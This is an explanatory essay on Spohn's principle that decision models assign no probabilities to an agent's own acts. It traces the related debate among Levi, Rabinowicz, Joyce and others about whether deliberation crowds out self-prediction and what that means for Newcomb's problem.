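# Spohn's 1977 paper and the thesis that deliberation crowds out prediction

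## What Spohn's 1977 paper argues

Decision theory studies how people choose, or ought to choose, when they are unsure what their acts will lead to. Most versions use one set of numbers to represent what a person believes and another to represent what she wants. Wolfgang Spohn (1977) argued in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model* that the first set must not represent any beliefs about which act she will choose. Most of the article, which appeared in the philosophy journal *Erkenntnis*, compares the mathematics of four decision models. The argument about one's own acts takes up barely three pages near the start.

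A credence is a person's subjective probability for a proposition, a number from 0 to 1. The conditional probability P(A|H) is the probability of A on the supposition that H is true. Utility measures how much a person values an outcome, and the expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

A student is deciding whether to study for an exam. She gives herself a 0.8 chance of passing if she studies and a 0.2 chance if she doesn't. Passing is worth 100 to her and failing is worth 0, but studying takes effort, which lowers the value of either outcome by 20. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × (−20) = 60, and not studying has 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 0 = 20. So she should study, and this calculation doesn't require the probability that she *will* study.

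The four models in the comparison come from Leonard Savage (1954), Peter Fishburn (1964), Richard Jeffrey (1965), and Duncan Luce and David Krantz (1971). All of them rank acts by expected utility, but they attach the probabilities and utilities to different things. Spohn leaves out measurement, which occupied most theorists at the time. They wanted to prove that if a person's preferences meet certain conditions, an observer can derive her probabilities and utilities from them. Spohn says he has nothing new to add on that, and he doubts that only such proofs could justify the concepts. He points out that philosophers of science generally accept theoretical concepts that nobody can define in terms of observations. One model can therefore be better than another on conceptual grounds, before anyone asks how to measure its quantities.

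### The principle and Spohn's reasons for it

The most important conceptual claim in Spohn's paper is the no-probabilities-for-acts principle: an adequate quantitative decision model must contain no subjective probabilities for acts, either openly or in hidden form. He means unconditional credences that one will perform an act one is now deciding whether to perform. He makes one exception, qualified with "perhaps", for trivial conditional probabilities, namely that an act has probability 1 given itself and probability 0 given an incompatible act.

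Acts in this sense are things the agent controls completely, but only relative to the model. Spohn's example is going from here to there. Something might stop the agent on the way, so she does not control the walk absolutely. A simple model can omit such hindrances and represent the whole walk as one act, but a finer model that includes each step cannot, because she may then have probabilities for arriving that depend on how the steps go. Spohn's *Grundlagen der Entscheidungstheorie* (1978), a German book that grew out of his dissertation, adds that the principle covers only acts still open to the agent, so she can have credences about other people's acts and her own past ones.

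Spohn gives two reasons. The first is that act probabilities play no role in choosing. The agent picks the available act she likes most, however probable it was. How much she likes an act depends on what she thinks would result from it and how much she likes those results. The student's totals are 60 and 20 whether she thinks of herself as diligent or lazy. Spohn adds that decision models are supposed to capture the beliefs and desires that others can infer from a person's choices and preferences. If an agent's act probabilities could vary while her choices and preferences stayed the same, nobody could infer those probabilities, and it would make no sense to ascribe them to her. In his 1978 book, Spohn calls this the real reason for the principle.

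Strictly, this conclusion is about models. Spohn writes of act probabilities "if they exist at all", so a person may well have some opinion about what she will do, but he denies that the opinion belongs in a description of her decision.

His second reason is that the bets an agent accepts on her own acts don't reveal credences in those acts. Decision theorists commonly hold that a person's credences can be read off the bets she will accept at small stakes. Someone with a credence of 0.3 in rain, for example, should pay up to 30 cents for a ticket that pays a euro if it rains. Spohn argues that when the bet is on the agent's own act, whether she accepts depends on what she would gain, not on the odds or on what she would lose. She accepts if the gain is large enough to make the act her most preferred option, and otherwise she declines.

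In the book, Spohn imagines being offered 30 marks to see a certain film. He would probably agree, but he would refuse for 3 marks. In neither case would it matter how much he had to pay if he stayed away. He concedes that "bet" is hardly the right word for this deal. Still, anyone who believes in act probabilities must explain how else they are revealed.

An obvious objection is that people often talk about the probability of their own acts. Spohn's example is the remark that he is very unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter. He takes this to mean that he is unlikely to face a decision in which wearing shorts would be best, because the temperature is unlikely to pass 20 degrees, nobody is likely to offer him 1,000 marks to do it, and fashion is unlikely to prescribe it. Such remarks also concern acts that the speaker does not yet have to decide on, and they are out of place once he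 has to make up his mind.

The book adds a case closer to the moment of choice. A visitor finds Spohn considering his next move in a correspondence chess game, and Spohn says he will probably castle. If the visitor keeps asking whether he really believes that, Spohn will eventually snap that the question is whether he really *wants* to castle.

The first half of the reply about the shorts reinterprets every forecast of one's own conduct, including forecasts about next year, while the second half exempts future acts. The book admits that the principle still has to be reconciled with the probabilities people often assign to their future acts. In *The no probabilities for acts-principle*, Marion Ledwig (2005) argued that the principle is better read as covering acts the agent can perform now. Spohn himself came to a similar view. According to Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation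 Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, a 1999 report by Spohn allows a person to assign probabilities to her future acts but not to her present ones.

### From acts to the events that depend on them

The principle has a consequence that does much of the work in the rest of the paper. Call an event A act-dependent if its probability differs according to which act the agent performs, so that P(A|H) and P(A|not-H) are different numbers for some act H. The probability of A is an average of the two, weighted by the probabilities of doing and not doing H:

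P(A) = P(A|H) × P(H) + P(A|not-H) × (1 − P(H))

Solving for P(H) gives

P(H) = [P(A) − P(A|not-H)] / [P(A|H) − P(A|not-H)]

Let H be studying and A passing. The student's probability of passing is 0.8 if she studies and 0.2 if she doesn't. Suppose she also has an unconditional credence of 0.35 that she will pass. Together, these commit her to a credence that she will study of P(H) = (0.35 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.15 / 0.6 = 0.25. So if a model contains the two conditional probabilities and must not contain P(H), it must not contain P(A) either.

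If an event does not depend on the agent's acts, the fraction's denominator is zero and nothing follows about P(H), so the event can keep its probability. Spohn also infers from the result that anyone who ascribes to an agent an unconditional probability for an event assumes that she takes the event to be independent of her acts.

On this view, a model of the student's decision can give her no overall credence about whether she will pass. This is harder to accept than the principle that she has no credence about whether she will study, since studying is up to her.

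Rabinowicz points out that an agent's conditional probabilities can also determine the probability of an act, if she has one pair for the event given the act or its absence and another for the act given the event or its absence. If the student's credence that she studied is 4/7 given a pass and 1/13 given a fail, these numbers combine with her 0.8 and 0.2 to yield 0.25 again. Spohn's wording already rules this out, since it exempts only the trivial conditional probabilities.

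### The four models

Savage's model has a set of possible states of the world, each with a probability, and a set of possible consequences, each with a utility. A state and an act together determine exactly one consequence, so Savage can treat an act as a function from states to consequences. Because the states have unconditional probabilities, they must be independent of the acts.

The exam example shows what happens when the act affects the states. If the states are "pass" and "fail", not studying is better by 20 in each, since it saves the effort, so it has the higher expected utility whatever probability the student gives to passing. The model then recommends not studying, which is plainly bad advice. To use Savage's model properly, she has to find states that her studying does not affect, such as the exact questions on the paper, and describe them so fully that state and act together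 determine whether she passes. Spohn says that such states are difficult or even impossible to find in many simple situations.

Savage's model also restricts utility by giving a consequence the same value in every state, whereas an afternoon at the pool is worth more in a heatwave. The modeller could include the weather in the consequence, but then the weather appears in the model twice, which Spohn finds unattractive. Savage knew of both difficulties. Spohn quotes a later paper in which Savage asks whether a theory of preference should insist that acts never affect events and that events never affect well-being.

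Fishburn's model removes both restrictions at once. It merges the states into the consequences and gives each act its own probability measure over them. The expected utility of an act f is then

U(f) = Σ V(c) × P_f(c),

where V(c) is the utility of consequence c and P_f(c) is its probability under f. The student has one measure for studying, with 0.8 on passing, and another for not studying, with 0.2. The act only labels a measure and is never itself an event with a probability, so Fishburn's model satisfies the principle. Every Savage model can be rewritten as a Fishburn model by taking pairs of state and consequence as the new consequences.

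Fishburn had also pointed out the reverse translation, which takes as states all the ways in which acts could be matched with consequences. For the student there are four: she would pass either way, she would pass only if she studied, she would pass only if she did not, or she would fail either way. Multiplying her conditional probabilities gives these states probabilities of 0.16, 0.64, 0.04 and 0.16. Each state is a conjunction of statements about what would happen if she did one thing or the other, and Spohn thought it better to avoid such statements and probabilities for them. He is more cautious in a footnote, where he mentions work by Allan Gibbard and William Harper which suggests that this way of describing decisions might be superior.

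Jeffrey objected to Savage's strict separation of the things people believe from the things they want, since a person can both expect rain tomorrow and want it. His model therefore uses a single collection of propositions, including acts, and assigns each a probability and (except for the impossible proposition) a utility. Brian Skyrms (1990) writes in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* that Jeffrey also wanted to handle cases where the states depend on the acts, without using causal notions. Because acts are among the propositions, they have probabilities, so the model explicitly violates the principle.

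Spohn's 1978 book supports the point with a numerical example. In Jeffrey's model, the utility of "A or B", for incompatible A and B, is the average of their utilities weighted by their probabilities. Suppose an agent has only two possible acts, with utilities 20 and −10, and the proposition that she does one or the other has utility 0. The acts must then have probabilities 1/3 and 2/3 respectively, so the worse act is more probable, which Spohn finds unacceptable. This objection is weaker than it looks, because Jeffrey's model permits the result without requiring it. If the utility of "one or the other" were 10 instead of 0, the better act would have probability 2/3.

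Spohn's other example is more telling. A diner who prefers ice cream to fruit does not mind whether the menu offers "ice cream" or "ice cream or fruit", since she can have ice cream either way. In Jeffrey's model, the second offer is generally worth less than the first. That would be right if the restaurant rolled dice to choose her dessert, but when she chooses it herself, the offer should be worth as much as its best option.

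Spohn concludes that deleting the probabilities he objects to from Jeffrey's model leaves a model that differs from Fishburn's only in minor points. The same issue of *Erkenntnis* included a short paper by Jeffrey (1977), *A note on the kinematics of preference*, which cites Spohn's article. In his book, Spohn refers readers to Jeffrey's defence.

Luce and Krantz violate the principle less visibly. They also wanted to allow for acts that influence events. For example, someone who takes the plane cannot have a car crash on the way. So they represent an act as a function defined only on the states compatible with it, and they compute its expected utility from probabilities conditional on that set of states. Spohn argues that the states compatible with an act are exactly those in which the agent performs it. The set of those states is therefore the event that she performs the act, and the model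 gives that event a probability. Even a reader who rejects this identification has to admit that some events in the model depend on the acts, and by the result about act-dependent events, this is enough to show that the model violates the principle.

Spohn keeps the model but reinterprets it. On his reading, only functions defined on all the states represent available acts. A function defined on only some of the states represents one of these acts under the hypothesis that the agent has learned that the true state is among those states. This eliminates the act probabilities, but the advance on Savage that Luce and Krantz had hoped for is also lost, because the states are again independent of the acts.

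The title refers to Luce and Krantz's treatment of utilities. Spohn argues that they generalize Savage there, and not in their treatment of probabilities, where they intended to. Luce and Krantz assign expected utilities directly to their restricted functions, without starting from a utility for each consequence. Spohn works out what these expected utilities are averages of. In the finite case, an act can be restricted to a single state, and the utility of the restricted act is the value of getting its consequence in that state. Value therefore attaches to pairs of state and consequence, so the pool can be worth more in a heatwave.

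Spohn judges Fishburn's model the best of the four because it is equally general about utilities and is the only one to lift the restrictions on probabilities without breaking the principle. But it does worst on measurement. Spohn remarks that deriving one probability function and one utility function from preferences already seemed a remarkable feat, and that deriving a whole family of probability functions would be a much greater one. Fishburn and Michael Balch had done this only with objective probabilities introduced from outside.

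### How new the principle was

Spohn presents the principle as a rule that nearly all theorists follow and consider too obvious to state, let alone defend. Savage's and Fishburn's models already conformed to it. He also thinks his objection to Jeffrey underlies a criticism that Joseph Sneed published in 1966. Sneed showed that one natural way of including conditional plans in Jeffrey's model, together with a seemingly harmless independence assumption, forces an act and its omission to have a probability of 0.5 each.

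Related claims about deliberation were older still. Rabinowicz distinguishes two theses about an agent who is choosing. The weak thesis is that she does not assign probability 0 or 1 to any of her options, and the strong thesis is that she assigns them no probabilities at all. He finds versions of the weak thesis in the economist G. L. S. Shackle in 1958 and in the philosophers Carl Ginet, David Pears and Alvin Goldman between 1962 and 1970. He names Spohn and Isaac Levi as the foremost defenders of the strong thesis. Levi coined the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction", but in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007) he thanks Spohn and Teddy Seidenfeld for pushing him to the strong thesis. He also credits Spohn with the insight that the uselessness of act probabilities in deliberation is an argument against assigning them. Spohn can therefore fairly claim to have turned a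 tacit habit into an explicit rule, argued for it, and used it to judge between models.

The 1977 paper mentions Newcomb's paradox, the problem that later made the rule controversial, only once, in a sentence that also mentions causality and freedom of the will. A footnote there refers the reader to Spohn's dissertation for the details. Spohn added the chapter on Newcomb's problem, along with other parts, when he revised the dissertation into his 1978 book.

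## Whether betting shows that we lack probabilities for our own acts

Levi's slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction" covers two theses that Rabinowicz separates. The weak thesis rules out only probabilities of 0 and 1 for an agent's present options, while the strong thesis rules out any probabilities for them. If someone is deciding whether to take a job, only the strong thesis rules out her thinking it 70% likely that she will take it.

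Levi words the weak thesis differently. He says that while choosing, the agent must regard each of her options as a serious possibility, meaning that nothing she fully believes rules it out. An option can have probability 0 and still be a serious possibility, for example if she is choosing among infinitely many equally likely numbers. When there are only a few options, the difference rarely matters.

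Neither thesis has to mean that people cannot predict themselves. Rabinowicz suggests a milder reading, on which a person can predict her choice as an observer of herself but cannot use that prediction as the one choosing. Her credence would then not have to disappear when she deliberates. It is hard to see why it should, since she may have good evidence on Monday about what she will choose on Tuesday, and she still has that evidence on Tuesday.

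### Spohn's argument with numbers

The main arguments for the strong thesis rely on betting rates. A betting rate is the price at which an agent would as readily buy a bet as sell it, divided by the prize, with both measured in units of utility. Suppose that price is 90 for a bet that pays 200 if it rains. Her betting rate for rain is then 0.45. Many theorists identify this number with her credence, because a credence of 0.45 makes her expected gain zero (0.45 × 110 − 0.55 × 90 = 0).

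Spohn claimed that an agent's willingness to bet on her own act depends on what she stands to gain, not on the odds. In Rabinowicz's reconstruction, she has two options, A and B, and B is better by 4 units. She will bet on A and do it only if the net gain from the bet, the prize minus the price, exceeds 4. If the prize is 15 and the price is 10, the net gain is 5, so her best plan is to take the bet and do A. If the prize is 6 and the price is 4, the net gain is only 2, so she declines the bet and does B. But the price is two thirds of the prize in both cases, so if she had a betting rate for A, she would accept both bets or decline both. She therefore has no betting rate for A, and if credences are betting rates, she has no credence that she will do A.

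Rabinowicz objects that the reasoning works only if she is certain that she will do A once she has taken the bet. If she has doubts, she may refuse a bet with a net gain of 5, since she could lose the 10. She would have to be certain that she will act rationally, and not only that A is under her control, because betting on an act is not the same as deciding to do it. But an agent who is certain that she will act rationally, and can work out which option is rational, is already certain what she will do, which contradicts the weak thesis. Spohn surely did not want to defend the strong thesis by denying the weak one.

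Rabinowicz then repairs the argument so that it no longer needs certainty. With no bet on offer, the agent thinks she will probably not do A. When someone offers her 15 for 10, she thinks she will probably take the bet and then probably do A, so her credence in A goes up. But a betting rate is a disposition to take bets if anyone offers them, and should not depend on whether anyone does. Her credence in A therefore can't be a betting rate.

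The repaired argument risks ruling out credences about later acts as well as present ones. A bet today on whether she will go running next Sunday also gives her a reason to run, so by the same reasoning she would have no credence about Sunday. Rabinowicz therefore imagines that she forgets the bet as soon as she has taken it. The bet then gives her no motive on Sunday, and the price she would pay today can reflect her credence. She has no time to forget if she must decide on the act and the bet at the same moment, so the argument still applies to present choices.

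A forgotten bet is an odd fiction, but the betting account already relies on other fictions. For example, someone who offers to sell you a bet on a horse may know that the horse is lame, so the offer can lower your credence that the horse will win. Theorists therefore imagine a bookmaker with no inside knowledge.

Rabinowicz accepts the repaired argument's conclusion that an agent has no betting rates for the options she is choosing between, but he denies that she therefore has no credences about them. Credence is the strength of a belief, and betting is a bad way to measure it when the offer of a bet would change the belief.

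### Levi's argument

Levi treats the act and the bet as a single choice. Take the student from the previous section, for whom studying has an expected utility of 60 and not studying has 20. Someone offers her a bet at price P that pays 10 if she studies. She now has four options:

| Option | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Study and take the bet | 60 + 10 − P |
| Study and refuse the bet | 60 |
| Don't study and take the bet | 20 − P |
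| Don't study and refuse the bet | 20 |

At any price up to 10, taking the bet and studying is at least as good as any of her other options. She would therefore pay up to 10 for a prize of 10, so her betting rate for studying is 1. If this rate is also her credence, she is certain that she will study. By the weak thesis, not studying is then no longer one of her options.

The same steps apply whenever some options are better than others, so the rules of rational choice would never exclude any of an agent's options. Levi sees no contradiction in this, but he thinks it would rule out any interesting account of rational choice. To avoid this result, he bars the agent from assigning probabilities to her options.

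Spohn concluded that the agent has no betting rate, whereas Levi derives a betting rate of 1. The difference comes from the size of the bets. A prize of 10 is too small to change the student's choice between options that differ in value by 40, so she would pay up to the full prize for a bet on studying and nothing for a bet on not studying. If the gain from a bet on not studying exceeded 40, she would take the bet and not study. Small bets therefore give a rate of 1 for studying and 0 for not studying, while large bets give no constant rate. Her bets don't depend on how diligent she thinks she is, whatever their size.

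Ties raise a further problem for Levi. Suppose two options are equally good, and the agent may bet on either one but not both. Rabinowicz points out that by Levi's reasoning she would pay the full prize for either bet, so each option would have probability 1, which is incoherent. Levi answers that no rational agent would pay full price for both bets, and that only the bet on "one or the other" has a rate of 1. This doesn't address Rabinowicz's case, in which she never takes both. Levi's procedure uses the highest price she would pay for each bet separately while she is free to choose the act, and that price is the full prize each time. This is a reason to doubt that the procedure measures belief.

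Rabinowicz's main reply is that being willing to do two things together does not imply being willing to do one of them alone. A motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle may be happy to swerve into the next lane and accelerate, but if he is unsure whether he will swerve, he won't want to accelerate. Likewise, the student is willing to study and bet at a price of 10, but if she doubts that she will study, she should not take the bet considered by itself.

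Levi answered in 2007 that such doubts cannot arise in his example. Studying and taking the bet is one of the student's options, and having an option means being sure that she will carry it out if she chooses it. If she considers the bet by itself and wonders whether she will study, she has stopped deliberating about studying. She may then predict her own behavior as she would anyone else's without interfering with any deliberation.

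Levi is right about his own case. But if the student controls both the act and the bet, the price she would pay reflects what she prefers to do, not how confident she is that she will do it. Levi agrees that we cannot infer a degree of belief from a betting rate in this setting. He also says that his argument always depended on identifying credences with betting rates, though he had not said so in print. And he concedes that an agent can coherently have act probabilities while she deliberates, though they are just a "useless epiphenomenon" because she cannot use them to calculate the expected utilities of her options.

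This concession turns the strong thesis from a claim about which credences an agent can have into a rule about which credences belong in an account of her choice. The rule is close to Spohn's no-probabilities-for-acts principle, and it depends on the claim that act probabilities are useless. Elliott (2016), in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction*, replies that a useless attitude can still exist. In Savage's model, how much an agent would like a particular state of the world to obtain makes no difference to her choice, since her acts cannot affect which state obtains, but nobody infers from this that she doesn't care about states such as whether it rains.

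### A bet that gives no motive

Ordinary bets fail because they give the agent a reason to act, so Rabinowicz looks for a bet that doesn't. The agent commits herself to a bet on her act at a fixed price and prize, without knowing whether she will have to buy or sell it. If she does the act, she wins the prize if she had to buy the bet and pays it out if she had to sell. As long as she has no idea which it will be, the commitment gives her no motive for or against doing the act.

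Suppose the student's credence that she will study is 0.6, and the prize is 10. At a price of 6, buying has an expected gain of 0.6 × 10 − 6 = 0, and so does selling. At a price of 5, buying has an expected gain of 1 but selling has an expected loss of 1, and at a price of 7 it is the other way round. In general, for an act A, a prize S and a price C, the expected gains are

buying: P(A) × S − C

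selling: C − P(A) × S

The two values are negatives of each other, so one is a loss unless both are zero. An agent who judges the commitment by the worse of the two accepts it only when both are zero, that is, when her credence P(A) again equals the price divided by the prize, C/S.

The result depends on the rule that someone this uncertain should choose the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. Rabinowicz notes that Levi's own rule gives a different answer. At a price of 6, committing and refusing have the same expected value, but the student could lose 6 by committing and would lose nothing by refusing, so under Levi's rule she refuses. Rabinowicz also admits that the test is hardly practical, because people usually have some idea whether they will have to buy or sell, and even a slight suspicion gives them a motive.

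A defender of Levi can give a stronger reply by combining the commitment with the act, as Levi did with the bet. If the student is going to study anyway, then at a price of 6 she gains 4 if she has to buy and loses 4 if she has to sell. Judged by the worse case, the commitment is acceptable only at a price of 10, which again gives a rate of 1. To get 0.6, she has to value the commitment by her forecast of what she will do rather than by the choice she is about to make. The test therefore can't persuade anyone who doubts that she has such a forecast while choosing. It does show that if she has one, it can in principle affect what she would accept.

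### Belief apart from bets

James Joyce (2002), in *Levi on causal decision theory and the possibility of predicting one's own actions*, argues that Levi relies on a flawed model of how to measure belief. He grants that the usual wagers can't reveal an agent's credences about her present options, but this makes those credences hard to measure rather than incoherent. Similarly, a hot thermometer dipped in a thimble of water changes the water's temperature, but the water had a temperature beforehand.

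The reply works only if something other than bets makes it true that a person has a particular credence. Elliott suggests that the person's response to evidence could do this, since an account of credences should include how people form them as well as how they affect choices. For example, Elliott knows that he usually picks a caffeinated drink over a decaffeinated one, so he is confident that he will do so again, even while he is choosing. Joyce's objection therefore works against the betting arguments, but it does not address Levi's claim that credences about one's own acts are useless.

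Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, complains that critics of the thesis have overlooked its best version. Her target is Alan Hájek, whose *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) rejects the betting arguments along with most others. Following Berislav Marušić, she compares two people considering running a marathon. One has kept 30% of her past resolutions to exercise. The other would certainly train, but has a 30% chance of getting a place in the race through a lottery. A bookie should offer the same odds on both. But the first runner would be mistaken to think of her 30% as the second thinks of hers, because whether she keeps training is up to her.

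On Vavova's view, the first runner learns from the figure that training will be hard and that she might need help. Vavova does not conclude that the runner should ignore the figure or that she has no credence. She says that deliberation "complicates" prediction. She suggests that the runner might be more confident of success than the statistics warrant, or might treat them as weaker evidence than lottery odds, but does not develop either idea in detail.

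This is more plausible than the strong thesis partly because it concerns later acts rather than the one being decided on now. The runner is deciding today whether to make a resolution, and the 30% is her chance of keeping it over months of training. Spohn (in his later work) and Levi both allow credences about future acts. The two sides disagree about choices like which wine to have at dinner, which Vavova finds too easy to be interesting.

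### How much of the dispute is verbal

Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, argue that the two sides often mean different things by "credence". In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey defined a person's credences by the gambles she would accept. Liu and Price imagine that she has a bank of switches and uses each one to accept or decline a gamble. Her settings reveal her credences about other things, but they can't reveal one about a switch she is setting now. If someone offers her money for turning it on, the money just becomes part of what that setting is worth to her. So on Ramsey's definition the strong thesis is true of present acts.

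A broad enough definition of credence makes the thesis false. Liu and Price imagine an agent whose phone estimates what he will do from his shopping history and dinner reservations. If we count the phone's estimates as his credences wherever he has none of his own, then he has credences about his present options. They admit that the example is trivial. Rabinowicz and Joyce, however, mean a person's own beliefs, and the example gives no reason why the agent could not draw the same conclusions from the same evidence himself.

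Their explanation is what philosophers call transparency. If someone asks whether you believed yesterday that it would rain, you search your memory, but if they ask whether you believe that it is raining now, you look out of the window. You answer a question about your own mind by thinking about the weather. In *Heart of DARCness* (2019), Liu and Price take from the philosopher Richard Moran the idea that the same holds for action. Someone who asks herself "What am I going to do now?" normally answers by considering what would be best to do, not by studying her habits. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) similarly distinguishes asking whether you will lose from asking whether to lose. Either answer gives you a view of your future, but a decision rests on reasons for acting.

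Liu and Price illustrate this with a guest at a bed and breakfast. The owner asks whether he wants toast today and whether he expects to order it tomorrow. If he says yes about tomorrow and changes his mind overnight, he has only made a poor forecast. But if she asks whether he wants toast today and whether he expects to order it today, then on Moran's view she has asked the same question twice.

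Transparency is also supposed to explain why an agent has no credence about an act while she is choosing whether to do it. Elliott objects that on the strong thesis this credence vanishes when she starts to choose and reappears afterwards. Conditionalization, the standard rule for revising credences on new evidence, allows no such gaps. Liu and Price reply that ordinary thinking produces them all the time. Suppose a detective is 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she finds new evidence, and she spends the afternoon thinking it over. It would be misleading to say that she is still 75% confident, and she has not yet settled on a new figure. The comparison is imperfect, because the detective has learned something, whereas a person choosing a drink may have learned nothing new about her habits. Liu and Price acknowledge this difference and say that transparency accounts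 for it.

But transparency shows only that you don't make up your mind by weighing evidence about yourself. You may still have an opinion based on that evidence. The philosopher Howard Sobel argued, in a comment that Rabinowicz quotes, that if someone interrupts our deliberation to ask what we think we will do, we often find that we already have an opinion, and it is hard to believe that the question created it. Levi would say that we stopped deliberating in order to answer. Even so, we already had the opinion before we were asked, as the milder reading of the thesis allows.

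Liu and Price also regard Joyce's disagreement with Levi as mostly verbal. Joyce thinks an intention is partly a self-fulfilling belief about what one will do. He holds that a free agent need not fit her beliefs about her present acts to the evidence she had beforehand. Liu and Price think this is nearly what Levi meant. But Joyce says only that a deliberating agent may ignore that evidence, while they hold that she *cannot* take it into account.

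Defining "credence" would not settle the whole disagreement. In the slides for a 2009 talk, *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, Joyce describes act probabilities during deliberation as "just predictions about future behavior", which the agent bases on her current motives. When choosing an act would be evidence about what the act will cause, he has her use these predictions to recalculate the expected utilities of her options, but Levi's rule forbids this use of the predictions.

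## What the thesis does in Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, a player faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box, or both. Earlier, a predictor examined her, and he put the million in the opaque box only if he expected her to take that box alone. He is right about 90% of the people who take one box and 90% of those who take both. She knows all this when she chooses. Robert Nozick first published the problem in 1969, and philosophers still disagree about it.

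| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Evidential decision theory ranks acts by expected utility, using the probability of each outcome conditional on the act. If dollars measure utility, the values are

one box: 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000

both boxes: 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000

So the theory recommends taking one box. It does so whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05% (Neal 2026, *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*).

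Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they would bring about and ignores correlations that are not effects of the act. The player cannot change the contents of a box that the predictor has already filled. The causal calculation therefore uses the same probability p of a full box for both acts:

one box: 1,000,000 × p

both boxes: 1,001,000 × p + 1,000 × (1 − p) = 1,000,000 × p + 1,000

Taking both boxes is worth 1,000 more, whatever p is.

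### Two objections from the thesis

The evidential calculation needs the probability that the box is full given that she takes one box. The usual definition makes this a ratio:

P(full | one box) = P(full and one box) / P(one box)

The denominator is an act probability. If she has no such probability while she is deliberating, the ratio is undefined and she can't use evidential theory to choose.

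Rabinowicz replies that conditional probabilities can be basic. Someone can have a credence conditional on a supposition without having any credence in the supposition itself. Her credences then have gaps, which is acceptable if some complete set of probabilities would fit them. Liu and Price find the same idea in Ramsey and several later writers. The idea suits Newcomb's problem because the player gets her conditional probability of 0.9 from the predictor's record with people who took one box. She doesn't need to know how common such people are or whether she will be one of them.

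The reply requires changes to Jeffrey's theory, which originally assigned unconditional probabilities to acts. The player must also not assign probabilities to the choices conditional on the contents of the box, because combining these with the probabilities of the contents given each choice would determine the probability of each act, as in the exam example. If these probabilities were also 90%, each choice would have a probability of 0.5.

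Levi describes the predictor's skill in this reverse direction, as the probability of each choice given the prediction. Evidential theory requires the probability of the prediction given the choice, and to calculate that, the player also needs an unconditional probability that the box is full. If that is 0.5, then P(full | one box) is again 0.9. If it is one in 10,000, then P(full | one box) is only about 0.0009, and even evidential theory recommends taking both boxes. But combining any such figure with the reverse probabilities gives the player a probability for her own act, which the thesis rules out. Levi concludes that Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem, so causal and evidential theory don't conflict in it. His argument depends on how he describes the predictor. If the predictor is 90% accurate for each choice, as in Neal's version, the player already has the probabilities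 that evidential theory requires.

Causal theory has a different difficulty, because it uses an unconditional probability that the box is full. Suppose 60% of earlier boxes were full, and the player adopts 0.6 for her own box. If she also keeps the 90% figures, Spohn's formula for act-dependent events gives

P(one box) = (0.6 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.625

She has now predicted her own choice, which Levi says she must not do while deliberating.

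Joyce replied in his 2002 article that nothing in causal decision theory forces agents to make such predictions. He is right about this calculation. Deriving the act probability requires both the 0.6 and the 90% figures, but causal theory uses only the 0.6 and evidential theory uses only the 90% figures. Causal theory doesn't even need the 0.6 here, since taking both boxes is better at any value of p. Joyce's 2009 slides accordingly treat act probabilities as irrelevant to Newcomb's problem, though not to some other problems.

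A real player could easily know both the predictor's record and the share of full boxes, so here too the strong thesis is more plausible as a rule about which probabilities she may use than as a claim about which ones she has.

Levi thinks the thesis is compatible only with theories that rank acts by the probabilities of their consequences given each act, as Fishburn's model does. But this doesn't settle what the player should do, because such a theory can recommend either choice without assigning probabilities to her acts. If the probability of a full box is 0.9 given that she takes one box and 0.1 given that she takes both, she should take one. If the probability is the same given either act, she should take both.

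### Acts without causes

Spohn originally settled the matter by claiming that acts have no causes inside the decision model. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, restates the theory he had held since 1976 using diagrams in which arrows run from causes to their effects. A variable with an arrow leading into it needs a probability given each state of its causes. The no-probabilities-for-acts principle forbids such probabilities for acts, so no arrows lead into them.

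Spohn combines the thesis with a standard assumption, the causal Markov condition, under which a variable is independent of everything except its effects, given its direct causes. An act in the model has no direct causes, so it is independent of everything it doesn't affect, including the prediction. The probability that the box is full is then the same whichever act the player chooses, so the player should take both boxes. Spohn doesn't deny the predictor's record, but the calculation doesn't use it.

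The argument for taking both boxes depends on the Markov condition as much as on Spohn's principle. A model that gives a full box a probability of 0.9 if the agent takes one box and 0.1 if the agent takes both also obeys the principle, but it makes the prediction depend on an act that doesn't cause it, which the Markov condition rules out. An evidential theorist can therefore accept Spohn's principle and still take one box.

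The computer scientist Judea Pearl reaches a similar result from the opposite starting point, an outside observer who has probabilities for everything, including the player's acts. Suppose half of all players have a character that makes them take one box, the other half have a character that makes them take both, and the predictor recognizes either character 90% of the time. An observer who sees someone take one box should be 90% confident that it is full.

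Pearl then asks what happens if someone sets the act at will. He deletes the arrow from character to act, along with its probabilities, and keeps the rest of the model. The probability of a full box is now 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 for either act, so taking one box has an expected value of 500,000 and taking both has an expected value of 501,000. Pearl's observer has probabilities for the acts and drops them when she becomes an agent, whereas Spohn's agent never has them in her model. Spohn points out that his book had already described the deletion procedure in principle, without the diagrams.

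The deletion needs a justification, since the player may suspect that her character influences her choice. Pearl says that actions change the probabilities that acts normally obey. Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, gives a related defence in reply to Jeffrey, who had come to think that people who know of such correlations can't see themselves as choosing freely. Joyce argues that when a deliberating agent makes up her mind, she creates new evidence about what she will do, and this evidence can outweigh the old correlations. He therefore regards Newcomb's problem as a real decision and a counterexample to evidential theory.

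### Spohn's change of mind

People who take one box usually leave with a million dollars, while people who take both usually leave with a thousand. Causal decision theorists standardly reply that the predictor rewards irrationality and that nobody can do anything about it. Spohn accepted this reply for decades but eventually came to find it self-pitying. In his 2012 paper he argues that a causal decision theorist should take one box.

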